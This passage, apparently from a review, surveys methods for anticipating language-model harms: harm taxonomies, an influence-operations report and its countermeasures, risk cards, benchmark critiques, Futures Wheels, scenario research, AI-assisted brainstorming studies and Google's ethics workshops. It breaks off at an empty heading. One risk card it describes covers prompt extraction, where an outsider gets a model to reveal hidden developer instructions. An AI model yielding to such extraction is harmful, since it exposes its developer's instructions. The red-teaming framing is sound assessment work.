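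The two papers have 23 authors between them, all affiliated with DeepMind and three also with a university. Starting inside a company made sense because few outsiders could examine a large model at the time. Weidinger and colleagues cite this limited access as one reason developers bear much of the responsibility for dealing with the risks. Employees may also be able to change a model while it is still in development.

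A literature review can make up for a missing discipline, but it finds only the harms that somebody has already written about. According to the report, harmful stereotypes vary from place to place, as with caste in India, and are often known only to the people affected or to researchers who have done fieldwork among them. The report proposes working with outside communities as a later step.

A staff workshop is also an awkward place to ask whether one's employer should stop. The 2021 report comes close to setting a condition for release when it says a model is not safe to deploy if its developers have not sufficiently mitigated harmful language. It does not say how much mitigation is sufficient or who should decide.

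### The influence operations workshop of October 2021

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) covers a much narrower subject. It defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to sway a target audience's opinions, whether or not the message is true.

OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory collaborated for a year. They sent participants a white paper, and in October 2021 they brought together 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy for two days. Months of further research followed, and many participants commented on a draft. The report lists 23 of them, including Miles Brundage, who had co-written the summary of the GPT-3 workshop. It does not attribute opinions to individuals or claim that they all agreed, but readers can at least judge the range of expertise from the list. The project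 had far more preparation than the GPT-3 workshop seems to have had, but the report did not come out until January 2023, 15 months after the meeting.

To describe the threat, Goldstein and colleagues borrowed a framework from the disinformation researcher Camille François, who divides campaigns into actors, behaviours and content.

Actors are the people who run the campaigns. If text becomes cheaper to produce, more people can afford to run one, and firms that sell propaganda as a service may gain an advantage by automating it. Behaviours are the tactics. A propagandist could run a larger campaign, test messages on several platforms at lower cost, or adopt a new tactic such as a chatbot that argues with people one at a time. Content is the message, which a model could improve for propagandists who know little of their target's language or culture. Investigators can often recognise fake accounts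 by a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical error, and they often discover campaigns because many accounts post the same text. A model that writes fluently and differently each time would remove those clues.

This division helps clarify the GPT-3 workshop's unresolved dispute about the cost of propaganda. Cost mainly affects how many actors take part and how much they produce, whereas persuasiveness depends on content. Goldstein and colleagues roughly estimated cost-effectiveness. They concluded with high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, but said it was unclear exactly how.

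They also listed the main unknowns, including when easy-to-use tools would appear. Propagandists had started using computer-generated profile pictures once websites offered them to anyone with an internet connection, and the report suggests that without such tools they might have used these pictures less or not at all. Developers could take this as a warning that a simple interface may do as much to spread misuse as a more capable model.

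### Four places to intervene

For the remedies, the group asked what a propagandist needs in order to succeed, and looked for ways to deny each of those things.

| Stage | What the propagandist needs | A possible countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model design and construction | A model that writes realistic text | Developers make the output easier to detect |
| Model access | Reliable use of such a model | Providers restrict who may use it and how |
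| Content dissemination | A way to spread the text | Platforms ask for proof that a human is posting |
| Belief formation | An audience that the text can sway | Schools and other institutions teach media literacy |

The report assesses 14 countermeasures by the same four criteria. Technical feasibility is whether anyone can build the measure. Social feasibility is whether law, politics and the interests of those involved would allow it, and whether one organisation could act alone. Downside risk covers side effects such as censorship. Impact is how much the measure would reduce the threat if it worked. For example, removing all AI-written text from the internet is impossible, although it would have an enormous impact. Warning people about such text is easy but would achieve little.

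Goldstein and colleagues describe several ways AI providers could restrict the use of their models. A provider could make applicants state their purpose and cut them off if they depart from it. It could also admit only trusted institutions, limit how much text each user can generate, or block certain kinds of request.

Restricting access to models is technically feasible, since some companies already controlled access through an API, but it is much harder socially. Each provider loses customers by being strict, and propagandists can move to the most lenient one, so the measure works well only if providers act together. It also harms legitimate users and gives a few companies more power. Its impact depends on how much better the restricted models are than those anyone can download, which no single provider controls. Restrictions substantially hinder propagandists only if that gap is large,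 so the assessment needs redoing whenever a strong open model appears.

OpenAI, one of the hosts, provided an example of the incentive problem. It had originally asked applicants to explain what they wanted GPT-3 for, but a month after the workshop it dropped its waiting list and moved to a faster, more automated sign-up.

DeepMind's 2022 catalogue has less of this detail. Its short entry on disinformation gives limiting and monitoring use as the main remedy. That is reasonable advice for a single company, but the entry does not show how much the remedy's success depends on the company's competitors.

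The question about downsides produced some of the least obvious findings. Training a model to be truthful might make it more persuasive in propagandists' hands than one that often lies, because most successful campaigns build on something true. Readers may also trust a fake account more if it has passed a test meant to show that its user is human.

Goldstein and colleagues did not rank the 14 measures or say which were worth trying, but left that to the organisations that could carry them out. The table for each measure contains short written judgements rather than scores, which avoids false precision, but two companies could read the same assessment and reach opposite decisions. The group also left out ways of changing what propagandists want, such as threats of retaliation, and ways of repairing the damage after a campaign has succeeded.

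The report briefly considers Emily Bender's question of whether "don't" is a possible answer. It says the most reliable way to keep large language models out of influence operations is not to build the models. It then calls a complete halt extremely unlikely and discusses how to build them differently. Two of the six writers did their part of the work for OpenAI, and the report acknowledges that their backgrounds may have biased it. It also says the group did not represent many of the communities that influence operations might affect, and recommends surveying the people most at risk.

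### Risk cards for a particular product

A company launching a product needs something more specific than DeepMind's list. In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) object that taxonomies are "too broad" for assessing a single deployment. They distinguish between hazards, harms and risks, which people often confuse. A swimming pool is a hazard, a drowning is a harm, and the risk depends on how likely a drowning is and how serious it would be. Similarly, a model's tendency to make up facts may be a high risk when people ask it about politics and a low one when they use it to write fiction. A general taxonomy can name hazards and harms but cannot measure risk, which depends on the users and the setting.

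DeepMind's researchers would probably accept this. They deliberately left out specific applications and wrote that what counts as safe enough may depend on the field. The disagreement is about whether to stop at the list.

A risk card is a short standard form about one risk, which different teams can reuse for different models. It contains:

- the name and description of the risk
- its place in existing taxonomies, including DeepMind's
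- who could suffer, and what kind of harm
- evidence of the harm, or a realistic scenario
- what has to happen before the harm occurs
- a sample prompt and the harmful text that a real model wrote in response

According to the card for hate speech, readers may suffer psychologically and the targeted group socially. The publisher may face legal trouble, but only if it publishes the text without disowning it. Another card covers prompt extraction, in which an outsider gets a model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions. This causes harm only if the instructions are genuine and the outsider recognises and uses them. These conditions are probably the most useful part of the form, since each is a point at which a team might prevent the harm.

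To use the cards, a team first writes down exactly what the product does and which version of the model it uses. It then selects the relevant cards and chooses assessors, who should include members of the groups at risk. For each card, the assessors try by hand to make the model produce the harmful output, and record both failed and successful attempts. They report the results and add anything new to the public collection. Derczynski and colleagues prefer people to automatic detectors partly because detectors go out of date. Some detectors marked every message containing "toot" as profane, which people noticed when they applied them to the social network Mastodon, where posts were called toots.

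For the veterans' chatbot, a team would probably choose cards on private data and on harmful medical advice. DeepMind's entry on leaks focuses on text from the web, so the team would also need to ask whether later versions of the model would be trained on what the veterans typed, which is closer to what went wrong at ScatterLab.

Derczynski and colleagues included a risk in their starter set of cards only if they could document a harm, and left out risks mentioned in the literature without evidence. Others can add a card once somebody has documented the harm, but a team that relied only on the cards could miss many of the anticipated risks in DeepMind's catalogue. The cards are also less helpful to a company that sells a model for general use. The advice for a model with no particular use or audience is to go through the full set, so the company again has a broad range of risks to consider.

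The cards also leave open who should assess a model. Derczynski and colleagues write that an organisation has an inherent conflict of interest when it assesses its own model, and that a standard form and an open process can reduce this conflict but not remove it.

### From a foreseen harm to a test

Many developers prefer a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, because it is quick to repeat on each new version. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) gives some of the reasons why such scores can be a poor guide to real-world harm. Ten of the twelve researchers had also worked on DeepMind's taxonomy, and the group wanted to know why it was so hard to turn the harms they had foreseen into good tests.

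They concluded that the designer of a test has to settle six matters:

- what exactly the harm is
- whether it lies in a demeaning portrayal, an unfair share of resources such as jobs and loans, or worse performance for some groups
- whether a single output is harmful, or only a pattern across many
- the surrounding text, the application and the society in which people use it
- who suffers, which could be the person described, the reader, the apparent author or society at large
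- which groups of people to compare

Each of these can change the result. A model that writes "he was a doctor" once has done nothing wrong, but a model that makes nearly every doctor male may reinforce a stereotype, and only a test with many samples will detect this. "They should all be killed" looks violent on its own, but not when the sentence before it is about computer experiments with a bug.

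Rauh and colleagues then compared 17 existing benchmarks on these points. All were in English, and most used short passages. Only four covered outputs that are harmful in themselves. None of the 17 directly measured unfair distribution of jobs, loans or services, although DeepMind's catalogue included that kind of discrimination. The benchmarks mostly measured harm to the people a text describes, and much less often harm to its readers.

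Their main example of a mismatch is the Perspective API, a program that scores how toxic a text is. Its makers trained it on online comments, including some from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, to help human moderators find remarks that might drive people out of a discussion. Researchers then used it to score language models, often to measure a different harm, the harm a text does to the people it describes. The program also scores each comment without the conversation around it. Its documentation lists fully automated moderation as a use to avoid.

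Some foreseen harms may be impossible to measure by testing a model's text. A benchmark can count how often a model endorses a conspiracy theory, but Rauh and colleagues note that this does not measure whether such text undermines democracy. This is partly because a developer can test only two of the four stages of an influence operation before release, the model and its access controls. The other two, the spread of the text and its effect on people's beliefs, depend on platforms and audiences outside the laboratory.

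## Structured methods for tracing consequences, with and without AI

Futurists and planners have long used methods that start from one change and trace what would follow, in a diagram or a story. These methods can be used to explore effects on families, schools and markets that benchmarks cannot measure. They also trace the events that lead to a harm, which catalogues of harms usually cover only briefly. Researchers have recently adapted the methods to AI and begun using language models for some of the tracing.

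### Three rounds of a Futures Wheel

The Futures Wheel dates from the early 1970s and needs only a pen and a sheet of paper. A group writes an event in the middle of the page and asks what would happen next. The answers form a ring around the event. The group then asks the same question about each answer to form a second ring, and again for a third. Fröhling and colleagues report that three rounds are usually enough. In the last round, facilitators often ask what new risks and benefits the chain of consequences creates for the original subject, which brings the discussion back to the technology.

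*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) adapts the wheel for teams that develop AI products. The central event is the product becoming mainstream, and a consequence goes into the first ring only if everyone finds it plausible.

Suppose the product is a soft toy with built-in AI that answers children's questions about science. Three branches of its wheel might look like this:

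| First round | Second round | Third round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children take their questions to the toy instead of a parent | Parents hear less about what confuses their children | Schools find out later which children are falling behind |
| Children confide in the toy | A child tells only the toy that an adult is hurting them | Child-protection services, which rely on adults to report abuse, learn of fewer cases |
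| Children whose parents know little science get good answers at home | More of them start school interested in science | Science courses attract pupils from a wider range of families |

No test of the toy could measure the harm at the end of the second branch, but the manufacturer can work on the middle step before launch. Testers can tell the toy about abuse and see what it says, and the company can decide whether anyone should be alerted. A list with the entry "weaker child protection" would give the engineers much less guidance.

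Longer chains are also less certain. If each of three steps has a 60% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a 22% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The final event may be more likely than that, because it can also happen in other ways. The wheel has no step for estimating these probabilities, so a group that wants them has to add a forecasting exercise.

### Scenarios, and who gets to write them

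A scenario describes a future situation that could grow out of present events and trends. Military planners used scenarios in the 1950s, and businesses and governments adopted them later. Scenario writers choose a technology, a setting and a date, and turn what they know into a short story that people without technical training can discuss. They usually write several, because the aim is to prepare for different futures rather than predict one.

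In a scenario about the toy, a seven-year-old might tell it that she is afraid of her mother's new boyfriend. The toy answers kindly and suggests talking to a grown-up she trusts. The company keeps the recording, but nobody listens to it. Readers must decide whether somebody should have listened, and whether they would buy their own children a toy whose maker listens to the recordings. This conflict between protection and privacy is hard to see in the wheel's short phrases. Some ethicists write similar stories, called technomoral scenarios, about the product of the team they work with.

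A story can also mislead, because its writer decides whose life to describe and what goes wrong, so it matters who writes it. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed a decade of papers in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists. They screened 555 records and kept 59 papers that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. The method had quickly become popular, with 40 of the 59 papers published between 2022 and 2024. Twenty-one were mainly about AI.

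People without professional expertise in the technology helped to write or evaluate the scenarios in 64% of the papers. That sounds inclusive, but the reviewers also graded how much power these and other participants had:

| Level of participation | What participants could do | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consult | Rank, rate or comment on what the researchers offered | 21 |
| Include | Change scenarios that the researchers had started | 13 |
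| Collaborate | Help to create scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Lead the work and decide its outcome | 5 |

The other three papers had no participants besides their authors. In 19 of the 21 papers at the lowest level, experts alone wrote the scenarios, so participants often reacted to a future that someone else had imagined. The five papers at the highest level included work with young Black adults in the United States and with an indigenous community in Namibia and Angola. A developer that invites the public to comment on its own scenarios may learn little beyond what people think of the harms it has already considered.

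The papers seem to deal mostly with the near future. Only ten aimed mainly to anticipate threats, and Barnett and colleagues found that these followed the "hot topic" of their year: smart homes in 2019, virtual and augmented reality in 2022 and 2023, and AI in 2024. This is partly because the reviewers excluded wholly fictional technologies. But a separate 2025 review of futures research in human-computer interaction, by Camilo Sanchez and colleagues, found a similar short-term focus. According to Fröhling and colleagues' summary, the studies in that review rarely considered the next 10 to 50 years, and seldom traced how an effect in one area, such as the economy, would spread to politics or law.

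### Asking about benefits, and about not building

The GPT-3 workshop barely covered benefits, and DeepMind's catalogue left them out. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is a method for surveying the public about both benefits and harms. Respondents first think of uses for two versions of AI, "Tech-X" and "Tech-X 10", so that researchers can compare near-term technology with more capable systems further off. For each use, respondents describe the benefits of developing it and the harms that could come from the system's failures and from deliberate misuse. They also consider the harms and benefits of *not* developing it.

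Applied to the veterans' chatbot that Katzman and colleagues imagine, the questions might produce these answers:

| | If the department builds it | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits | Veterans have someone to talk to at night while they wait for a counsellor | The department stays under pressure to hire more counsellors |
| Harms | The chatbot mishandles a crisis, or someone uses a stolen conversation for blackmail | Veterans in the backlog go on waiting without support |

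The right-hand column is unusual because it makes abandoning the project an ordinary option with its own benefits and drawbacks, which is close to what Emily Bender asked for at Stanford in 2021. It also prevents a team from comparing a flawed chatbot with an idealized service that has no waiting list.

However, "not developing" needs a careful definition. The department can decide against its own pilot, but if OpenAI or Anthropic withheld a general-purpose model, another company might release something similar. The alternative to release would then be a delay or a different supplier. The answers also show what people hope for and fear, which a developer should know, but respondents may be wrong about what a system could do. Participants can correct each other more easily in a workshop than in a survey.

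### The first AI tools for imagining harms

By 2024 several groups had built tools that use a language model to suggest consequences. ExploreGen generates possible uses of an AI technology and the risks of each. *Simulating Policy Impacts* used a language model to write many scenarios exploring how well a policy under the EU's AI Act might work. Three researchers who worked on it were in a group that later reviewed scenario research. Only two of the 59 papers in that review used scenarios written by a language model.

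In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a tool changes how its users think. Farsight works inside the software where developers write prompts, the instructions to a language model. It finds news reports about accidents with similar applications and has a language model suggest uses, people who might be affected, and harms. Developers can edit all of these suggestions.

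The researchers recruited 42 people who build prototypes of AI applications. Each participant first listed, without help, the harms of a program that summarises emails. Three groups of 14 then used either Farsight, a simplified version of it, or an existing written guide to examine a program that detects abusive text. Finally, all participants listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. On average, Farsight users named 2.4 more harms than in their first attempt, users of the simplified version named 3.0 more, and users of the guide named slightly fewer.

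Before the exercise, most participants started from ways the model could fail. Afterwards, more of them started from the people who would use it, and one said they had moved on from "protecting the AI company". They did the last task unaided, so they seem to have learnt a way of thinking rather than copied suggestions. The experiment covered a single session, so it cannot show whether the habit lasted. Seven raters judged how likely and how severe the harms were, and the averages did not change significantly.

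### Simulated participants compared with people

Fröhling and colleagues went further and replaced the participants in a Futures Wheel with "agents", by which they mean copies of a language model that have been told to play a role. They chose four AI uses at different points on the nine-level technology readiness scale:

- a chatbot companion that offers conversation and emotional support (level 9, in wide use)
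- the AI toy (level 7)
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative (level 5)
- a "death app" that would match people seeking an assisted death with providers (level 2, a concept)

Each run used six agents, all copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that the researchers chose partly for its speed and low price. Each agent had an attitude to AI described in one or two words, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". The agents worked through three rounds without seeing each other's answers. Each then sorted its own final consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases, and another model removed duplicates. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each use. On average, a run produced 86 consequences for the toy, including 27 distinct risks, and 110 for the griefbot, including 47 distinct risks. When the researchers pooled the runs, they found few new risks after about the twentieth.

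For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in Futures Wheels on a website. The experts' professions matched the uses: teachers for the toy, psychologists for the griefbot, and doctors and nurses for the death app. Of the 84 participants, 48 worked without help and 36 could ask an AI for suggestions. They all worked individually, so the study compares agents with people filling in a form rather than with a workshop.

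Another 290 experts, recruited through an online panel, then rated the risks without knowing where they came from. They included lawyers, designers, software developers and managers of AI projects. Of these, 170 rated 110 risks identified by the agents, and 120 rated 89 risks identified by people. The table gives the range across the three uses that people worked on both with and without AI: the toy, the griefbot and the death app. Each figure for people pools the answers of six participants, to match the number of agents in a set.

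| Source of the risks | Distinct risks per use | Share judged systemic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 26–32 | 92–100% |
| Experts alone | 7–17 | 12–100% |
| Laypeople alone | 14–20 | 43–50% |
| Experts with AI suggestions | 23–33 | 24–63% |
| Laypeople with AI suggestions | 13–33 | 24–31% |

"Systemic" here means a wide-reaching harm that can spread through society. The experts' 100% is based on only seven risks, all for the death app. AI suggestions helped the experts list as many risks as the agents did, but most of those risks were still about individuals or families. Laypeople often wrote about personal and immediate losses, such as "People could lose their jobs", while the agents wrote like consultants, about compliance costs and market confidence.

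The abstract of the paper says that experts' risks were judged more likely than the agents'. The detailed results, which combine experts and laypeople, do not support this. The average likelihood ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| AI use | Agents | People alone | People with AI suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI toy | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.46 |
| Griefbot | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.75 |
| Death app | 3.79 | 3.81 | 3.69 |

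Only two of the six comparisons with the agents show a clear difference in how likely raters thought the risks were. Raters thought the agents' risks were likelier than those named by people alone on the griefbot and by people with AI on the toy. The agents' risks received higher average severity ratings in all six comparisons, although one passage in the paper states the opposite. These figures combine experts and laypeople, so they cannot show whether experts named likelier risks than laypeople did.

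Seven specialists also reviewed the lists in interviews. The paper calls them "domain leaders", although four were doctoral candidates. They judged about three-quarters of the agents' risks to be systemic, and several said that a ready-made list meant they didn't have to start from scratch. They rejected some items as too generic. One pointed out that data breaches happen with any AI, and another doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion.

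The specialists also added 19 risks. One was that a child might report abuse only to the toy, as in the second branch of the wheel above. Others were that children might grieve when a company discontinues a toy, griefbots might take over arranging funerals, and local governments might use a death app to pressure vulnerable people. These risks are more specific than most of the agents' output, and a developer could address several of them.

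### What the ratings can show

The raters judged how likely, severe and useful a risk looked on a card. Nobody observed whether any of the risks came about, and for the griefbot and the death app there was little or nothing yet to observe. The question about likelihood gave no date or threshold, so nobody could check a rating of 4 for "social isolation among children is widespread" as a forecast. The study shows that agents can describe risks that experts find credible, which is a much weaker result than showing that agents can foresee harm.

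The design also made it easier for the agents to do well on systemic scope. Their instructions for the third round asked for systemic consequences, defined the term, and required them to state each consequence as a present certainty. The resulting risks are full of words like "globally" and "widespread", and a rater would find it hard to call a worldwide collapse of trust a local problem. Unless the human participants had equally specific instructions, part of the gap reflects the wording of the task. Before rating anything, the experts had to agree that an example chosen by the researchers was systemic. The study dropped those who did not, which may have removed people with a stricter definition of the term.

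The counts also somewhat overstate the number of distinct consequences, because the program that removed duplicates looked only for items with exactly the same meaning. The final list for the chatbot companion includes "widespread mental health decline", a population-wide deterioration in physical and mental health, and a global rise in mental health emergencies. All three end with a heavier burden on health services. A person editing the list would probably have merged them.

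Even experienced raters can disagree widely about how likely or severe a harm is. All seven raters in the Farsight study had worked on responsible AI, and three of them scored each harm. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, so the average of three scores is weak evidence about any particular harm. Four of the seven raters had also co-written the paper, though they did not know which tool had produced which harm.

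Ratings are more informative about whether a team could use a risk in discussion. Raters found the agents' risks for the griefbot more useful for policy than those from people working alone (4.03 against 3.16 out of 5), but found no clear difference for the toy. They also said they would have to learn more before they could engage with the agents' risks, which is a real drawback in a two-hour meeting.

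A better test would be to take a language model whose training data ended before a product came out, have it list the product's risks, and compare the list with what was later reported. A newer model may just repeat those reports from its training data. Fröhling and colleagues found that researchers had already documented most of the risks the agents listed for the chatbot companion, the most familiar of the four uses.

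### An AI assistant in a team workshop

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia tested AI in a setting closer to a real pre-release exercise, with teams in the same room. They reviewed earlier tools for assessing AI's impacts and found eight, including Farsight and ExploreGen, all designed for individuals. They began with five workshops, involving 28 people, to find out what help teams wanted. An early version of their assistant put new ideas on the team's digital whiteboard every five to seven minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version waited for a request before offering hints, refining and grouping the team's ideas, or looking up real incidents.

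The researchers then ran ten workshops with 54 participants from universities and companies in Cambridge, Oxford and London. Each team had 105 minutes to list benefits, risks and remedies. Some teams used a Futures Wheel. Others used empathy mapping, in which a team picks a person affected by the product and describes what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Free discussion was the comparison. Six teams considered a chatbot companion, and four considered a medical system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the teams for each product had the AI assistant.

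For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 242 items, 48% more than the 163 from teams without it. Much of the gain was in benefits, which rose from 29 to 68. Panels of five raters, drawn from 90 people with legal or AI engineering jobs, found the AI-assisted items more plausible and more likely, but hardly more original. For the kidney system, the paper reports 22% more items with AI, but its own counts, 138 against 98, give about 41%. Quality improved on only a few measures there. The risks were more specific to the product and the remedies looked more effective. Govers and colleagues conclude that the assistant amplifies the expertise participants already have. These results fit that conclusion, but another possible explanation is that the model had less information about transplants.

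These comparisons involve very few teams. Ten workshops covered ten combinations of product, format and assistance, so apparently only one team tried each. The chatbot result compares three teams with three others, and the kidney result two with two. The statistical tests use many ratings, but adding more raters cannot rule out that one group happened to be more talkative or better informed. The result is promising, but other researchers should repeat it with more teams before a developer relies on the 48% figure.

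Participants' comments on timing are probably of more practical use. They wanted to think of their own ideas first, and turned to the assistant when they were stuck or running out of time. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI, and its most popular function was sorting the notes. One participant admitted that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said", which is a reason not to leave the AI's contribution to the end of the session.

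The chatbot teams with AI also ended up less anxious, more confident in their ability to assess risks, and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend or relative. The average score for recommending it was 2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97 without AI. Govers and colleagues present these changes as improvements, but in an exercise meant to inform a release decision, they could equally be a warning. The teams felt better about the product even though they had listed more risks, and the remedies that may have reassured them existed only on the whiteboard.

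The two 2026 studies differ on whether people or AI take a more systemic view. Govers and colleagues found that people's risks were more systemic and longer-term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could do. The most likely explanation is that the studies gave different instructions. Fröhling's agents had to produce systemic consequences, whereas the teams and their assistant were looking for problems that a developer could fix. The people in the workshops could also build on each other's ideas, while those filling in a form alone could not. Neither study shows that AI in general thinks more broadly or more narrowly than people do.

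### Why experts miss things

Training partly explains which kinds of risk people identify. The six psychologists who considered the griefbot without AI help listed 17 risks, of which 15 were social, two were technological and none were legal, political or economic. They wrote about isolation and unresolved grief, but not about who owns a dead person's messages. The AI agents classified 11 of their 32 griefbot risks as legal.

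Fröhling and colleagues summarise such differences with an index of diversity over six categories (political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal). If pᵢ is the share of risks in category i, the index is

H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln 6

The index is 0 when every risk falls in one category and 1 when the risks are spread evenly. For the griefbot, the psychologists scored 0.20, laypeople 0.24, experts with AI suggestions 0.42 and the agents 0.71. The index measures how many subjects a list covers, so a list of silly risks could score well.

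Another reason is that people think more abstractly about things that are remote in time or place, happen to others or may never happen, according to a psychological theory by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. Many effects of a new model are remote in all these ways. An abstract picture leaves out the details of how one failure causes the next, which a group needs to fill in the outer rings of a futures wheel.

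Experts may also share assumptions that none of them questions. No expert or layperson in the Futures Wheel sessions, with or without AI, named an environmental risk. The agents generated none either, and the output of two other language models that the researchers tried hardly mentioned the environment. The waste that mass-produced AI toys would create came up only in an interview with a specialist in children's technology.

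Mixed groups should help most with the first of these problems. In one team workshop, a participant who worked in policy suggested that chatbots should need approval like that which the US Food and Drug Administration gives to medicines, an idea a team of programmers might not have considered. But neither study compared a mixed group with a uniform one on the same task, so the evidence for mixing is limited to examples like this. A group with mixed professions can still be similar in other ways. Every participant in the early workshops had a degree, and the average age across the whole study was 31. Adding laypeople is not enough by itself, since those who considered the griefbot focused on social harms almost as much as the psychologists did.

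AI suggestions do not reliably widen the range of subjects. For the griefbot, people who had them scored higher on the diversity index than people who worked alone. For the toy, laypeople scored 0.15 with AI and 0.50 without it, while experts scored about the same with or without it. Language models learn from existing text and tend to repeat majority views, as Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge, so they are unlikely to suggest an entirely new kind of harm. The designers' choices also affect the output. In a pilot without assigned attitudes, over 90% of the agents' final consequences were risks, so the researchers added optimistic and curious agents to get more benefits. The balance of risks and benefits therefore reflects the attitudes the researchers assigned and is not evidence that the product would do more good than harm, or the reverse. The assistant in the team workshops used DeepMind's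 six risk areas to look for gaps, so it was likely to miss harms outside those areas.

The two studies also differ on whether people or AI should list possible consequences first. Fröhling and colleagues propose that AI agents write a broad list for people to judge and correct, though they suggest testing the reverse order too. The workshop participants preferred to start with their own ideas. Neither study measured which order finds more consequences, but starting with people seems safer, because they cannot forget the AI's suggestions once they have read them and lose little by consulting it an hour later. If the team also marks which ideas came from the AI, it can check a year after release whether those were the ones that mattered.

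## Workshops and embedded dialogue with development teams

Some foresight exercises recruit the people building the technology, because they can change it. At Google, the engineers, designers and managers of a single project spend a day or two discussing how their work might affect other people. The Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) programme places a social scientist or humanist in a laboratory, usually for 12 weeks, to talk through decisions with the researchers as they make them. Both are meant to change how people see their jobs, in the hope that they will build something different.

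### Google's case for starting with teams

Google staff held more than 70 workshops between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. Lange, Keeling and colleagues, who developed the workshop method, give the fullest account in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026). They call the method Moral Imagination, meaning the ability to notice that one's own view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views that raise new options or considerations.

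In *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023) explain why they work with whole teams. Google's teams have a lot of autonomy and often define a problem and develop a solution before recommending anything to executives. Review boards mostly step in after the team has made the main design choices. Ethics courses reach people earlier, but one at a time, and an engineer who returns with doubts may not know how to raise them or may fail to persuade anyone.

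This reasoning applies to a team building a feature or an application, but it is weaker for the release of a large language model, because executives would probably make that decision themselves, whatever one team concluded.

### Sign-up and the scoping talk

Teams volunteer for the workshops, usually through a team lead, a product manager or another member who asks for one. The organisers prefer this because engineers tend to resist ethics imposed on them. Volunteering does not fully solve the problem, since the person who signs up may not have asked the rest of the team.

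The facilitators then hold a scoping talk with whoever made the request. They ask what the team is building, why it wants a workshop and whether team relationships might hinder honest discussion. They also agree on the goals and check that the interest is genuine. The organisers recommend groups of 8 to 16, because in groups of 20 or more, people participated less and made shallower commitments.

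The scoping talk settles the goals and the method, to use Katzman and colleagues' planning terms. It barely changes the list of participants, because the participants are the development team. Users and other affected people are represented only by engineers playing their roles.

### The company that moved the rain

The workshop centres on a technomoral scenario, a story written to raise ethical questions. *Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete example with instructions for running it.

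In a scenario set in 2034, Intentional Rain Research, a company in Dublin, has learned to steer clouds by changing air pressure, using a huge machine-learning model of the weather. With United Nations backing, it sends rain to Dryland, where drought and wildfires have displaced thousands of people and ruined farming. Six weeks later, the rain has washed away topsoil and lowered Dryland's harvests. Rainfall has dropped sharply in an area to the south-east, and farmers in neighbouring Beeland are losing the honeybees that pollinate their fields. The company cannot explain what went wrong, and Beeland's president announces that the country does not consent.

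A facilitator reads the story aloud without passing judgement. The participants then divide into five roles:

- the Beeland Farmers' Association
- environmental activists
- journalists
- the company's engineers
- a spokesperson for the United Nations

Each group prepares an opening statement and questions for the others, then the groups hold a mock public hearing. Afterwards, the facilitator asks which moments stood out, what mattered most to each party, where their interests clashed, and what each party should do now and why.

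Keeling and colleagues provide notes on what a good discussion should cover. One issue is consent, since the company assumed that it knew what people in both countries needed. Another is that interventions in complex systems have side effects, so they suggest starting on a small scale and expanding only once there is evidence about the harm. Staged release follows the same reasoning. A third issue is power, because farmers now depend on a single company for their livelihoods. A team working on a language model could easily find a version of each issue in its own work.

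However, none of the five roles represents the farmers of Dryland, who stood to gain most from the rain and would face drought again if the company stopped. A hearing with these roles will probably focus on the harms, as the GPT-3 workshop did. Facilitators can easily correct this, and Keeling and colleagues point out that other combinations of roles raise other considerations.

Engineers play all the parts, which is harder to correct. An engineer playing a Beeland farmer can notice that farmers have interests, but has no special knowledge of bees. Real farmers would not reach even the lowest level on the scale of participation that Barnett and colleagues used, because nobody consults them. In another exercise, the team considers whose views are missing and how to include them, but it would still have to ask those people later.

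The story about rain is unrelated to the participants' own product, which Keeling and colleagues consider an advantage because people can look at a fictional technology without defending their own decisions. In most workshops, though, the facilitators write a scenario about the team's own technology, set five or ten years in the future and ending on a cliffhanger. In interviews for the 2026 study, facilitators consistently named this tailoring as the most important factor in a workshop's success. If the story was set too far in the future, participants stopped recognising their product.

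### From arguments to objectives

After the role-play has made the team question its usual view of its work, the facilitators lead a more systematic discussion of what values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects, what the team is responsible for and what it does not know. The team also has to decide which considerations matter most and what to do when they conflict, as when a safeguard that protects children may reduce their privacy.

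The facilitators offer terms such as "fairness", "autonomy" and "dignity" for intuitions that engineers may find hard to express. Early workshops used too much philosophy. Words like "deontology" (ethics based on duties) put people off, so the facilitators switched to plain language.

The workshop ends with "Responsibility Objectives", which commit the team to a particular investigation, design change or review. The team writes them into the documents it already uses to run the project. At Google these include OKRs (objectives and the key results that would show progress) and product requirements documents.

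For instance, the makers of the AI toy that Fröhling and colleagues studied might write that before the pilot they will tell the toy about abuse in 50 different ways, record its replies and decide whether the company should alert anyone. An engineer could work on that the following week, whereas a commitment to "take child safety seriously" would be much easier to ignore.

### Why engineers dismiss some workshops

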